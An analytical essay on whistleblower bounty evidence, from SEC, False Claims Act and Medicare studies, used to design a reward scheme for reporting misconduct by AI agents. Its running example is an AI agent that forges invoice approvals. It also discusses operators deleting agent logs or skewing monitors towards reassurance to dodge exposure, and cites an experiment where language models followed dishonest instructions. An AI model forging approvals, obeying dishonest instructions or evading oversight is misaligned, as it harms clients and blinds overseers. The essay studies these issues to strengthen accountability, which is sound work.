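Berger and Lee measured the likelihood of fraud with the F-score, a formula that estimates from a company's published accounts how probable a misstatement is. It draws on the company's performance, its use of outside finance, and the quality of its accruals, which are the revenues and costs it books before cash changes hands. They did not count proven frauds because a bounty that works might lead people to report more fraud, which would raise the number of proven cases even as actual fraud declined.

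The score avoids the problem of undetected fraud, but it can fall for reasons other than a drop in fraud. A company that raises less outside money may get a lower score without having become more honest. The financial crisis also fell in the years before the program, and the companies that state pension funds held may have recovered from it differently from the rest. Another bias probably makes Dodd-Frank's effect look smaller than it was, because the law also applied to the companies with earlier exposure and may have deterred fraud there too.

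Wiedman and Zhu (2023), in *The deterrent effect of the SEC Whistleblower Program*, also found that financial reporting fraud at American companies became significantly less likely after the program began. Spagnolo and Nyreröd (2019), in *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers*, report that an early version of the paper found that abnormal accruals, the part of reported earnings that normal business does not explain, fell by about 11%.

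The SEC's program reached all listed companies at once, so a before-and-after comparison must account for everything else that changed. Wiedman and Zhu adjusted for Dodd-Frank's other reforms and for economic trends. They also found that companies with weak internal compliance programs were more likely to change their reporting. This supports their interpretation, because employees of such companies are more likely to go straight to the SEC.

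*The Deterrent Effect of Whistleblowing on Insider Trading* (Raleigh, 2023) studies an offence that an executive can commit alone. Raleigh divided companies by how much the SEC's program had changed the likelihood of whistleblowing. At the more affected companies, insiders' profits from buying their own company's shares fell relative to the others, and insiders made fewer sales ahead of bad news. Profitable trades can be legal, so part of the decline could reflect more caution about lawful trades. The result also depends on having sorted the companies correctly.

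Laboratory experiments don't need such proxies, because the experimenter sees every offence. Spagnolo and Nyreröd describe a bribery experiment by Abbink and Wu (2017). Rewards strongly deterred illegal deals between people who met only once, but had less effect when the same people dealt with each other repeatedly, as most businesses do.

### What four groups of Medicare lawsuits saved

Leder-Luis (2023), in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, estimated the dollar value of deterrence from four groups of qui tam suits over claims on Medicare, the public health insurance program for people over 65 and disabled people. For each group, Leder-Luis estimated what Medicare would have spent if nobody had sued, using other kinds of care, or in one group other hospitals, where spending had grown in a similar way, sometimes in different years. The saving is the difference between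 estimated and actual spending over the next five years, minus any extra spending on substitute treatments.

| Alleged abuse | Settlements | Estimated saving |
|---|---|---|
| Inflated claims for unusually costly patients | $923m | $17.5bn |
| Promotion of Botox for unapproved uses | $600m | −$42m |
| Inpatient stays for a spine procedure suited to outpatients | $214m | $281m |
| Unnecessary hospital admissions | $172m | $1.2bn |
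| Total | $1.9bn | $18.9bn |

The total is about ten times the settlements, but 92% of it comes from the claims for unusually costly patients. The other three groups together saved about $1.5bn, compared with settlements of about $1bn. Spending on Botox rose slightly, perhaps because regulators approved it for migraines two months after the manufacturer settled.

The $17.5bn estimate depends heavily on how fast Medicare's extra payments for costly patients would otherwise have grown. These payments were about $500m a month in November 2002, when a whistleblower sued the hospital chain Tenet Healthcare. The main estimate assumes they would have kept growing at roughly the same pace. When Leder-Luis assumed instead that they would have stayed flat, the estimated saving for all four groups fell to $5.56bn.

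Hospitals had manipulated the formula Medicare used before 2004, so the five years include a period when Medicare paid under different rules. If the scandal prompted the new rules, the whistleblowers still deserve credit for the saving, but some of it would have come from closing a loophole rather than from hospitals' fear of another lawsuit.

These cases were also among the largest successful ones, accounting for about 7% of all the money health-care whistleblowers had recovered. Nearly two-thirds of the health-care suits in the records recovered nothing. Leder-Luis notes that the estimates compare Medicare with and without these lawsuits, not with and without the False Claims Act.

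Even so, the lawsuits look cheap. The federal government spent at most $108.5m on health-care whistleblower suits in 2018, so the lower estimate of $5.56bn would cover about fifty years of spending at that level.

Leder-Luis also identifies a weakness in the law, which gives the reporter a share of past overbilling even though much of the benefit comes from stopping future overbilling. A small fraud that would have continued for years is well worth exposing, but the reporter would receive little for doing so.

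### Reporters who cannot prove what they suspect

If money were the main obstacle, larger rewards should produce many more suits. *Privatizing Plaintiffs* (Nguyen and Perez, 2018) tested this on state false-claims laws that cover Medicaid, which the states and the federal government fund jointly. Federal law already offered a reward in every state, but only from the federal part of the recovery. If the two governments split the cost equally and the reporter's share is 20%, the reporter gets 10% of the whole recovery under federal law alone and 20% in a state that adds its own reward.

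Between 2004 and 2016, the state rewards did not reliably increase the number of suits. In a simple comparison, states that offered rewards had 0.11 more suits per million residents each year, when the average was 0.23. The difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant once Nguyen and Perez adjusted for other differences between states. Nguyen and Perez (2020) conclude that would-be plaintiffs are held back more by a lack of ability to bring cases than by a lack of incentive.

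Their explanation is plausible. A hospital employee who sees one strange bill cannot easily tell fraud from a doctor's judgment. Federal investigators, who can search everyone's bills, caught a doctor whose office had certified about 11,000 patients for home care through more than 500 agencies. At the payment company, a clerk who notices one odd payment is like the hospital employee, while the engineer who can read all the logs is more like the investigators. Doubling the bounty would do little to help the clerk, because what the clerk needs is access to the logs.

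The statistics support the conclusion less well. When Nguyen and Perez compared each state with itself over time, the margin of error ran from about a 40% fall in the number of suits to about an 85% rise. The 6.9% increase that Dey and colleagues found is well within that range, so the two results do not conflict.

The data also came from a Justice Department release of settlements. The department had joined 81% of these suits, close to the 80% that Leder-Luis reports for successful health-care suits and far above the 32% for all health-care suits. It's impossible to tell from settlement records whether higher rewards also brought more suits that failed for lack of proof.

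Nguyen and Perez also raise the concern that public investigators may do less when private reporting increases. After states raised their civil penalties to the federal level, their Medicaid fraud units opened about 16 fewer investigations per 100,000 enrollees (the average was 34). But adding rewards to the penalties made no statistically significant difference, so the rewards may not be the cause.

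### The European debate on rewards

European lawmakers have preferred to protect whistleblowers without paying them. *A Fresh Look at Whistleblower Rewards* (Nyreröd and Spagnolo, 2021) contrasts the American reward programs with the EU's whistleblower directive, which offers only protection. Some European competition authorities did pay for tips about cartels, but they paid little. In 2019 Britain capped such rewards at £100,000, while Hungary and Slovakia offered 1% of the fine, up to about €160,000 and €100,000 respectively.

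Evidence from the United States gives some reason to doubt that protection alone is enough. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 strengthened protection for employees who report fraud at listed companies, but Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that this had any effect. However, their sample ended only two years later, so employees had little time to respond.

One European objection to whistleblower rewards is their cost. Spagnolo and Nyreröd cite a 2014 Bank of England paper as one source of this objection and reply that nobody has backed it with a serious cost-benefit analysis. Their own rough calculation starts with the US tax authority's reward program, which by 2017 had received about 117,400 claims and helped collect $3.6bn, or some $30,700 per claim. The program's office had 36 employees, and paying them all the authority's highest salary for eleven years would have cost about $590 per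 claim. The same method shows a comfortable surplus for the SEC's program. They argue that both programs would pay for themselves even if the authorities would have recovered 90% of the money anyway.

The calculation counts only the staff of the whistleblower offices. It leaves out the investigators elsewhere who follow up the tips and the companies that have to answer them. Leder-Luis's upper limit for public spending, which includes investigators and courts, comes to about $244,000 per health-care suit. A lawsuit takes far more work than a tip, so the figures are not directly comparable, but following up tips clearly costs more than staffing the offices. The Medicare savings are therefore a better answer to the doubts about cost, at least for frauds that involve very large sums.

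Nyreröd and Spagnolo also think that critics have overstated the danger of worthless claims. The absence of extra frivolous suits in health care and the higher settlement rate after the appeals-court rulings support this view. But both findings concern lawsuits, which few people can bring without persuading a lawyer to take the case. The findings may not apply to tips, which take almost no money or effort to send.

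Their main example of the harm that poor treatment of whistleblowers can do is Wirecard, the German payments company that admitted in 2020 that it could not locate $2bn. The case is weaker evidence for rewards. Critics had accused the company of suspect accounting in 2008, 2015 and 2016, and the German financial regulator pursued the accusers for market manipulation. Paying people more to report fraud would not have helped much while the regulator refused to act on their accusations.

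### Whether companies looked harder at themselves

None of these researchers counted how often companies investigated a warning, audited their own books or searched their own records. Fraud can decline without any of that. A company that fears whistleblowers may add preventive controls without doing more policing, and its F-score could still fall.

Wiedman and Zhu come closest to an answer, attributing the decline in financial reporting fraud to better internal whistleblower programs and more capable members of audit committees, the directors who oversee a company's accounts. Either change could lead a company to look harder for fraud. But an internal program mainly helps management learn what employees already know, and a company may want that information chiefly to deal with a complaint before the SEC does.

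Audit fees don't clearly show whether companies looked harder for fraud, either. Berger and Lee found that the SEC's whistleblower program had no effect on these fees. More auditing would have raised them, but auditors who saw less risk of fraud might have charged less, so the two effects could have cancelled out. Audit fees also wouldn't include the cost of a company's searches of its own records.

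The operator's response also depends on how much a bounty raises the chance of exposure. In the $10m example, that chance was 10% for an operator that did not look, and looking was worth its cost only if the chance exceeded 35%. If a higher reward increased exposures by 6.9%, as it increased filings in the courts that Dey and colleagues studied, the 10% would become 10.7%. Under the generous reading of the health-care figures, in which 146 frauds are exposed instead of 100, it would become 14.6%.

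A new bounty could have a larger effect than an increase in an existing one, and operators might overestimate the danger. Spagnolo and Nyreröd describe a study of Israel, where tax collections rose significantly in high-risk sectors after the authorities opened a tip line with rewards in 2013. They paid only two rewards that year but had advertised the line heavily, so fear of informers may have mattered more than the tips. Without a similar effect, the operator in the example would still be better off not looking if exposure rose from 10% to 15%.

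## How companies respond to bounties: withholding information, retaliating, reporting first

A new bounty raises an operator's risk of exposure. The operator can reduce that risk by telling employees less, since it controls most of what they see, or by punishing those who report. It can also respond as the bounty's designers hope, by looking for violations and reporting them before anyone else does.

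### Why a bigger reward can lead managers to share less

Most of the work on withholding is theoretical. Nan and Zheng model a manager who may discover a product defect and then decides whether to tell an employee, who can fix it or report it to a regulator. With a moderate reward, the manager shares the information and the defect usually gets fixed, according to the McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*. With a very large reward, the employee would rather report the defect than fix it. The manager expects this and keeps quiet, so nobody fixes or reports the defect. Raising the reward past a certain point therefore leads to fewer reports.

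Zheng points to Theranos, the blood-testing company whose founder, Elizabeth Holmes, kept information about its faulty devices from most of the staff. The case shows how secrecy can do harm, but Holmes had plenty of reasons for it besides whistleblower rewards.

Banerjee, Hu and Kim (2024), in *Leaks, disclosures and internal communication*, weigh this harm against the misconduct that a bounty prevents. In their model a manager has $1 of company cash, invests some of it and diverts the rest for private benefit. The manager then tells an employee how the investment is doing. The employee needs the information to do the job well, but can also leak it to investors for a bounty. Because the manager's pay depends on the share price, exaggerating to the employee becomes worthwhile once investors listen to leaks. The manager's best message is

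*message = true cash flow + (b ÷ τ) × ε*

where *b* is the weight investors put on the leak, *τ* is the general cost of distorting the message, and *ε* is how easily this particular manager can distort it. A larger bounty leads the employee to put more effort into an accurate leak, so investors give it more weight and *b* rises. The share price then follows the company's real results more closely, which gives the manager a reason to invest more and divert less. But the exaggeration grows as well. The employee can't simply subtract it, because only the manager knows *ε*, and so the employee ends up working with poorer information.

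The outcome depends on *β*, Banerjee and colleagues' symbol for how much the company suffers when the employee misjudges the situation. The table shows the results of their equations when *β* is 2 and every other parameter is 1, a case they also plot.

| Size of bounty | Invested from each $1 | Expected value of the company |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| 0.5 | $0.56 | $0.53 |
| 1 | $0.66 | $0.49 |
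| 3 | $0.77 | $0.40 |

The manager diverts less each time the bounty rises, but the company is worth most with a fairly small bounty, unless *β* is low enough that its value keeps rising with the bounty. Banerjee and colleagues prefer better mandatory disclosure, which raises the company's value whatever *β* is. With better disclosure, investors rely less on leaks, so the manager has less reason to mislead the staff.

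A regulator can't use either model to determine whether a 20% or 30% share lies beyond the turning point, because the answer depends on quantities such as *β* and *τ*, which are hard to measure in a real company.

### Foreign companies that moved their accountants

Lin, Song and Wang (2025), in *Whistleblowing and Regulatory Arbitrage in Labor*, searched personnel records for signs that companies were withholding information. They followed 2,615 listed foreign companies with operations in the United States from 2005 to 2015. The SEC's whistleblower program covered the 965 that had registered with the agency, and the other 1,650 served as a comparison. After the program became law in 2010, the registered companies reduced the share of their accountants who worked in the United States by 1.6 percentage points relative to the others. This was 7% of the average share of 22.8%, or fewer than two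 people at the average registered company, which had about 26 accountants in the country.

Accountants are well placed to notice fraud, and the SEC can question them far more easily in the United States than abroad. The registered companies did not significantly change their other American staff, their American sales or their acquisitions, so they weren't simply leaving the country. They moved more accountants abroad if they did more business in corrupt countries or depended more on American customers. They also moved more if neither their home country nor the others they operated in had agreed to share information with American regulators.

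The companies made the shift by hiring fewer accountants in the United States rather than dismissing existing ones. Departures fell, most clearly among senior staff. Lin and colleagues suggest that new recruits have little loyalty to the company, and that dismissed senior accountants leave with sensitive knowledge and a grievance.

Berger and Lee's estimates suggested that the same program reduced accounting fraud. Lin and colleagues found that the registered foreign companies' reporting got worse, judged by the F-score that Berger and Lee used and by a measure of unexplained accruals. They argue that the results are compatible because a company based in the United States has to keep most of its accountants there, whereas a foreign one can move that work elsewhere.

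The registered companies were larger and more profitable than the rest, so Lin and colleagues weighted the comparison group to resemble them. The two groups had followed similar trends before 2010. The comparison is less able to rule out the effects of Dodd-Frank's other reforms, some of which applied to the same registered companies at about the same time. The evidence for a link to whistleblowing is mainly the pattern of who moved and where.

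### Withholding an agent's logs

Moving information about an AI agent is much easier than moving accountants. The payment company could delete its agent's logs after a week instead of a year, or record the payments but not the steps that led to them. It could let two engineers read the logs instead of twenty, or send the logs to a team in a country the adjudicator can't reach.

Suppose an operator does not look for misconduct by its AI agents, and a bounty would raise the chance that a violation is exposed from 10% to 16%. Deleting logs early would bring that chance back to 10%. If the chance of a violation is 20% a year and exposure would cost the operator $10m, early deletion saves it an expected $120,000 a year and also lowers its storage costs.

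The operator's own need for the logs is the main thing that stops it from deleting them. Engineers use logs to work out why an agent failed, so an operator whose agent keeps making ordinary mistakes will want to keep them. The operator has much less to lose by deleting them if its agent pays invoices smoothly and occasionally forges an approval.

Nan's *Whistleblowing and Information System Design* comes closest to modelling this decision. A manager chooses in advance how the company's warning system will work, and an employee who sees a warning can fix the problem or report it. Without the threat of whistleblowing, a manager who wants to maximise the company's value picks a perfectly informative system. If the reward for reporting is large enough, the manager may skew the system towards alarm when a defect seemed unlikely at the outset, or towards reassurance when one seemed likely. The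 manager does this partly because groundless reports could shut down something that works, not to cover up a crime. By the model's logic, an operator that already distrusts its AI agent would build a monitor skewed towards reassurance.

A bounty scheme for AI agents therefore needs rules about logs from the start. It could require operators to keep detailed logs for a fixed period and give a copy to a third party, and it could treat a missing log as a violation in itself. If a missing log cost the operator $1m, deleting logs to save $120,000 a year would lose money on average once the yearly chance of an inspection passed 12%. According to LexBlog, American prosecutors already require companies seeking leniency to retain their business records and deal with employees' use of disappearing messages.

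### How often companies retaliate, and what it costs reporters

Withholding information can't stop an employee who already has the evidence from reporting it. According to Iwasaki (2018), *Effects of External Whistleblower Rewards on Internal Reporting*, companies retaliate against such employees to stop them from collecting more evidence and to discourage future whistleblowers.

Retaliation appears to be common. Of the 17 employee whistleblowers in the frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied, 82% lost their jobs, quit under duress or saw their duties change significantly. Dey and colleagues studied a much larger sample of employees who filed qui tam suits, and only 21% of those cases involved no retaliation. Companies fired the whistleblower in more than a third of cases, harassed them in about 16%, threatened them in about 10% and demoted them in about 6%.

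The larger figures come from the whistleblowers' own lawsuits, and people who can also sue over retaliation have a reason to describe their treatment in the worst terms. People who faced no retaliation may also have been less inclined to sue.

The evidence on later careers is less bleak. Dey and colleagues traced 89 whistleblowers on a professional networking site and found that the average one had a new job within about a year. The new job was at least as good as the old one for 52% and worse for 10%, while 21% became self-employed. About eight years after the lawsuit, 58% had a job at least as good as the one they had left, although 42% worked in another industry and 24% in another state. These figures are probably too favourable, because people whose careers collapsed may be less likely to keep an online profile up to date.

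Dey and colleagues compared each whistleblower with a colleague of the same gender and similar age who held a similar position at the same company. The whistleblowers earned 7.3% to 8.6% less a year, or $5,500 to $6,500, depending on how long after the lawsuit income was measured, and they were still earning less after ten years. The researchers inferred income from the neighbourhood where each person lived, so they would miss a drop in income for anyone who stayed in the same house. Whistleblowers were no more likely to go bankrupt or divorce, but in the short term they faced more court judgments and claims on their property.

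A loss of $6,500 a year for twenty years adds up to $130,000, slightly less than the $140,000 that a whistleblower in the sample could expect as a reward. The payment company's engineer expected to lose $500,000, but engineers at companies that run AI agents may earn several times as much as the people in the sample. An engineer on $300,000 who lost 8.6% of that income each year for twenty years would lose about $516,000. The engineer's estimate is reasonable if highly paid staff lose the same proportion of their income, although Dey and colleagues found that the financial losses fell mostly on rank-and-file employees.

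The lawsuits also provide the most direct evidence on whether companies investigate when someone warns them. According to the whistleblowers, the company ignored the problem in most cases, tried to cover it up in 10%, and opened an internal investigation in only 6%. The true rate of investigation is surely higher than 6%, because a company that promptly investigated and fixed the problem would seldom be in the sample. Still, an internal warning was not enough at many of these companies.

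### When outside rewards displace internal reports

Businesses often object that rewards draw employees straight to the regulator, so the company loses the chance to correct the problem itself. British regulators gave this as a reason for rejecting rewards in 2014.

Iwasaki's model supports the objection only for very large rewards. In the model, an employee notices a crime the company is committing or about to commit. The employee can tell the compliance department, which makes the crime less profitable, and the company then decides whether to go ahead. If it does, the employee can report the crime to the authorities for a reward.

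As the reward for reporting outside the company grows, internal reporting first rises, then falls, and eventually stops. When the reward is small, the company knows the employee is unlikely to report outside, so it commits the crime regardless, and the employee gains nothing by raising the matter internally. A medium-sized reward makes the threat of outside reporting believable, so an internal warning is more likely to stop the crime, and employees who would feel guilty about the harm are willing to give one. When the reward is very large, employees don't warn the company because they would lose too much money if the warning prevented the crime.

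The available figures suggest that American rewards haven't passed the turning point. In one survey Iwasaki cites, of qui tam suits against drug companies, 18 of 22 employees had first reported internally. In another, covering suits in several industries, 96 of 107 had. About 83% of current and former employees who won SEC awards had either reported internally or understood that their superiors already knew. These figures leave out everyone whose internal report solved the problem, so they probably understate how often people report internally first. Dey and colleagues found that the share of whistleblowers who had reported internally did not fall after the court rulings that raised rewards.

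Iwasaki suggests that one reason employees report internally first is that a compliance department will act on weaker evidence than a regulator needs. An employee can raise a concern internally while still gathering proof. A complete log removes this reason. The payment engineer may have enough evidence for the adjudicator on the first day, so AI operators could see fewer internal reports than drug companies did.

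The engineer, however, discovered a violation that had already happened. An internal report can't undo it, so the engineer doesn't lose the bounty as Iwasaki's employee does. The engineer would lose it only under a rule that paid nothing once the operator had reported the violation. A scheme meant to encourage internal reports should therefore still pay the person whose internal report led to the operator's disclosure.

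### Lower penalties for operators that look and report

Arlen and Kraakman proposed that the law set a high penalty and reduce it for companies that monitor their employees, investigate suspicions and report what they find. The high penalty makes a company's promise to police itself believable, since breaking that promise would be expensive.

A company that had met all its duties would still pay a penalty equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection. If it paid nothing, it would have no reason to count the harm as a business cost and would do too much of whatever caused it. Suppose a forged approval does $1.5m of harm and 60% of forgeries are detected. The company should then pay $2.5m per proven violation, so it would get back 75% of a $10m stake.

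An operator that looks for violations has a 10% chance of having one in a year. It finds 60% of violations and, with 75% remission, forfeits $2.5m for each one it reports. Assuming for now that nobody else discovers the violations it misses, its expected forfeiture is $0.15m a year, and monitoring brings the total to $0.25m. An operator that does not look has a 20% chance of a violation and loses the full $10m if others expose it. Looking costs less than not looking once others expose more than 12.5% of violations, compared with 35% without remission.

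Tips will also reach some of the violations that monitoring misses, and the operator loses the whole stake for those. Counting them raises the thresholds to about 16% with remission and 44% without. The earlier figure of 42% without remission assumed that the 60% already included a few violations found by others. The table gives the expected yearly cost with these violations included.

| Chance that others expose a violation the operator has not found | 10% | 20% | 50% |
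|---|---|---|---|
| Not looking | $0.20m | $0.40m | $1.00m |
| Looking, no remission | $0.74m | $0.78m | $0.90m |
| Looking, 75% returned for self-reports | $0.29m | $0.33m | $0.45m |

At the original 10% chance of exposure, remission alone is not enough, because the operator still saves $90,000 a year by not looking. A bounty alone would have to more than quadruple that chance. With both, the chance needs to rise only to about 16%. The most generous reading of the health-care evidence put the chance at 14.6%, above the lower threshold of 12.5% but just short of 16%.

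A more lenient rule could give operators a reason to look without a bounty. At a 10% chance of exposure, an operator would gain from looking if it got back more than 90% of the stake. But it would then pay less than $1m for a forgery that did $1.5m of harm. Rewarding honest monitoring as well as reporting would be better, and closer to what Arlen and Kraakman had in mind. If an operator that had monitored properly also paid only $2.5m for violations it missed, the threshold would fall from 16% to about 13%. The adjudicator would have to tell real monitoring from a program that exists only on paper, and Coffee thinks leniency has failed on this point in the past.

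All these thresholds rest on the assumption that the operator reports whatever it finds. Once it has found a forgery, reporting costs $2.5m for certain, while silence has an expected cost of $10m multiplied by the chance of exposure. Silence is therefore cheaper if that chance is below 25%. The bounty helps here because anyone who discovers a forgery can also report it. The engineer who found this one has seen the log and could collect $2m, so the operator would be rash to assume that the chance of exposure is below 25%.

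Remission can weaken that threat if the bounty is a share of what the operator actually forfeits. At 20%, an engineer would receive $2m if the operator stayed silent and lost its full stake, but only $0.5m if it reported itself. Even if success were guaranteed, $0.5m would only equal the engineer's expected loss from retaliation. The scheme could avoid this by calculating the bounty on the full stake and paying $2m out of the $2.5m that the operator forfeits. It could also refuse remission to any operator that retaliates, so an operator that fired the engineer would risk losing $7.5m.

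### The Justice Department's 120-day window

Reducing or waiving penalties for operators that report first raises the question of how to treat a company whose employee reported before it did. Until August 2024, a company could not get the full benefit of self-reporting if the Justice Department's Criminal Division had already received a tip (Covington, 2024). A company that had just heard an employee's complaint could not know whether the employee had already gone to the department, so it had less reason to come forward.

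The department then created an exception. A company that receives an internal report from a whistleblower can still avoid prosecution if it reports to the department within 120 days, even if the whistleblower reported there first. It must also meet the usual conditions for leniency and give up its profits from the misconduct. According to Carlton Fields' *DOJ Launches Corporate Whistleblower Awards Pilot Program*, people who report internally can still claim an award if they take the same information to the department within 120 days. The engineer can therefore tell the company first without giving up the bounty.

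In March 2026 the department extended the policy to all its corporate criminal cases except some antitrust matters. Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* sets out the terms. A company that reports voluntarily, cooperates fully and fixes the problem will avoid prosecution unless there are aggravating circumstances. One that reports in good faith but narrowly fails to qualify can get 50% to 75% off the low end of the recommended range of fines. The 75% remission in the example equals the largest reduction available to a company in that second group.

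The new policy also tightened the deadline. Companies must now report "as soon as reasonably practicable" and within 120 days at most, even if they haven't finished investigating, according to the National Law Review. Under the conditions on the Justice Department's *Whistleblower Awards Pilot Program* page, updated in October 2026, the company must also report before the department contacts it. A company that waits until near the deadline therefore risks the whistleblower's report prompting the department to contact it first.

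Two programs announced in October 2026 increase the pressure to report quickly. The Justice Department (2026) will pay whistleblowers up front for fraud tips that lead to criminal charges, instead of making them wait until the government collects money. Health-care companies that disclose their own violations of the False Claims Act may pay less than half the usual fines (Appel, 2026, *DOJ, HHS launch self-disclosure pilot for health FCA violations*). Experts quoted in Law360's *Racing Against Whistleblowers Could Cost Companies* expect the cash rewards to make companies rush their investigations and report suspicions early, and warn that this could sometimes backfire.

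An operator of AI agents has ample time to search its logs in 120 days, but perhaps not enough to understand them. Anthropic's first search of its test records took about a day, but the company did not correct its account of why the models had broken in until September. An operator with a single early deadline would have to choose between reporting late and reporting something it might later have to retract. A scheme could instead require a short notice within days of discovery and a full account some months later, and let the operator keep its remission if it corrects honest mistakes in between.

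## Employees who see AI misconduct

A deadline for self-reporting puts pressure on an operator only if someone else might report first. At the payment company, that person was the engineer with access to the logs, but other employees see different evidence. A product manager writes the agent's instructions, a tester knows which tests it failed, and whoever handles the alerts knows which ones the company decided to ignore. Employees of the company that developed the underlying model may know that it behaved badly in testing and that the company sold it anyway.

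So far, insiders at AI companies have mostly disclosed what people decided or did. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports employees who raise concerns, collected 16 cases in which insiders spoke anonymously to journalists, and describes a sample of five. Four of the five fit this pattern. In one, insiders said that OpenAI had cut the safety testing of its flagship models from months to days. In another, a 200-page internal Meta document allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic conversations with minors. The fifth, from annotation workers at xAI, was about what a model had produced. AIWI relied on public sources and did not ask the companies to confirm the accounts.

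An employee can also hold useful evidence without knowing of any violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how inspectors could check compliance with an AI treaty, suggests asking employees whether their employer's declarations match what they know from their own work. Suppose the payment company declares that it keeps its logs for a year and that two people review every alert. An engineer could recognise either statement as false without having heard of a forged approval.

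### What employees may stop seeing

As AI systems do more of the work, employees will have less chance to notice what goes wrong, because agents and their monitors will read the files, messages and logs that people used to read. *AIs as Whistleblowers*, an essay about AI companies that automate their own research, warns that staff may lose the ground-level understanding they need to report misconduct.

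The same could happen at the payment company. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 invoices every working day and a clerk checks 20 of them at random. The clerk has a 2% chance of seeing a single forged approval, and still has to recognise it as forged. If the agent forges one approval every day, the clerk has a 99.4% chance of seeing at least one within 250 working days. Spot checks can therefore expose violations that an agent repeats often, but they will miss most of its rare ones.

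The operator's decisions are harder to hide from the staff. Somebody has to choose how many invoices the clerk checks, how long the company keeps its logs and whether anyone follows up an alert. An operator that wants to stop looking usually has to tell an employee to stop, and that employee may have a record of the instruction. Employees could therefore still be good witnesses to the operator's refusal to look, even if they know little about what the agent did.

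If the rule that makes a missing log a violation also covered ignored alerts, the clerk could earn a bounty without proving a forgery. This rule would work less well against an operator that never set up any checks, because it doesn't need to order anyone to stop checking. Its employees may not know that checks were possible.

### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Whether employees would report misconduct depends partly on their motives, and there is little evidence about those motives. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) looks for evidence in other industries. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one kept by the Government Accountability Project, an American group that works with whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. They spent about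 90 to 180 minutes on each case, using interviews and press reports to fill in 58 fields about the person, the wrongdoing and what followed. At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they exposed.

| Feature of the case | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Moral motive | at least 87% |
| Grudge | at least 33% |
| Financial motive | 27% |
| Retaliation | 57% to 67% |
| Damage to the whistleblower's career | 43% to 57% |
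| Death threats | 13% to 23% |
| Whistleblower sought anonymity | 13% |

The ranges allow for cases where the sources left the answer unclear. A whistleblower could have several motives. Beri and Baker found only one person, Harry Markopolos, who may have acted for money alone. He reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud.

Whistleblowers have a reason to describe their motives as moral. Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing accounts from different people and asking what each stood to gain. They also cite a study of drug-industry whistleblowers who had filed qui tam suits and could expect a share of any money recovered. Those whistleblowers still named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives.

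The low figure for financial motives is weak evidence about how well a bounty would work. Only four of the 30 people used a legal process that could have paid them. More importantly, the sample leaves out everyone who saw wrongdoing and said nothing. Suppose 100 employees each witness a violation and, with no reward on offer, ten report it out of conscience. A study of those ten would find that all had moral motives, even if a bounty would have persuaded another 20 to report.

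The lists also favour people who became famous and whose reports had some effect. Beri and Baker think this explains much of the low figure for anonymity, since anonymous whistleblowers rarely become well known. The effect on the retaliation figure is less clear, because a dramatic dismissal can make a case famous but fame can also protect a whistleblower. The retaliation figure is lower than the 79% in the qui tam suits that Dey and colleagues studied.

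These whistleblowers feared retaliation in at least 43% of cases and doubted that anyone would act on their report in at least 40%. Half first went to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% eventually reported outside it. This is a reason for an AI bounty program to fund investigators as well as awards.

Moral motives may also be weaker for the violations that AI agents commit every day. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes research by the legal scholar Orly Lobel, which found that material incentives had more influence on whether employees reported misconduct when it seemed minor and they felt no inner pressure to act. Few people would risk a career over a forged approval on an invoice that the client really owed. A bounty may matter more for such violations than it did in the famous cases, most of which involved fraud, safety violations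 and other misconduct that troubled people deeply.

### A whistleblower office for AI

Beri and Baker propose a single office that would receive and investigate tips about the whole AI industry. It would pay reporters a percentage of the resulting sanction, perhaps 10% to 30%, as the SEC does. They favour a higher share for AI unless the sanctions are large enough to compensate reporters for the careers they would give up. The share must stay below 100%, or a company and a reporter could break the law together, pay the sanction and split the surplus.

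The office would take anonymous tips through lawyers or an online platform, and it would advise people unsure whether they had seen a violation. Beri and Baker also suggest special visas for foreign witnesses. These visas would matter to many AI researchers whose right to stay in the United States depends on the employer they would be reporting.

Employees at the leading AI companies can lose a lot of money by reporting misconduct. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) cites self-reported figures that put an Anthropic engineer's median pay at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. Employees receive equity gradually and can sell it only at certain times, so dismissal can cost them several years' savings. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2m in equity by refusing to sign an agreement never to criticise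 the company. According to AIWI, that was 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

In the reporter's calculation, the payment company's engineer faced a 50% risk of losing $1m in earnings. An engineer who could also lose $2m in equity has an expected loss of $1.5m. With a 30% chance of success and a 30% share of the sanction, the bounty would cover that loss only if the sanction exceeded $16.7m, so the $10m stake would not be enough. A scheme for the largest developers therefore needs much larger stakes than one for ordinary businesses, or protection that extends to equity.

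### When people can see the instruction

Beri and Baker's cases all began before companies could hand work to AI agents, so they can't show whether people treat misconduct differently when a machine carries it out. Someone might object less to a dishonest instruction if only software has to follow it. Purcell, Köbis and colleagues (2026), in *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation*, tested this with a game based on reporting dice rolls. In such games, people usually earn more by reporting a higher number than they rolled. In this version, 600 people acted as principals and told an agent how strongly to favor profit over accuracy. Dishonest reports could cost a charity money. The agent was either another person or one of three language models.

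The principals asked for more dishonesty when the agent was an AI, and the AI agents were more likely to comply. Earlier research also involving Köbis had similar results. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that only about 75% of people stayed honest even when they had to give the machine explicit rules, markedly fewer than when they reported the numbers themselves.

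Purcell and colleagues then showed principals' instructions to 300 observers, who could pay to flag them. A flag transferred the principal's gain to the charity. Observers were more likely to flag more unethical instructions, with no measurable difference between instructions to a person and instructions to an AI. Because principals gave AI agents more unethical instructions, observers flagged more of those instructions, and the extra flags offset all of the added harm from delegating to AI.

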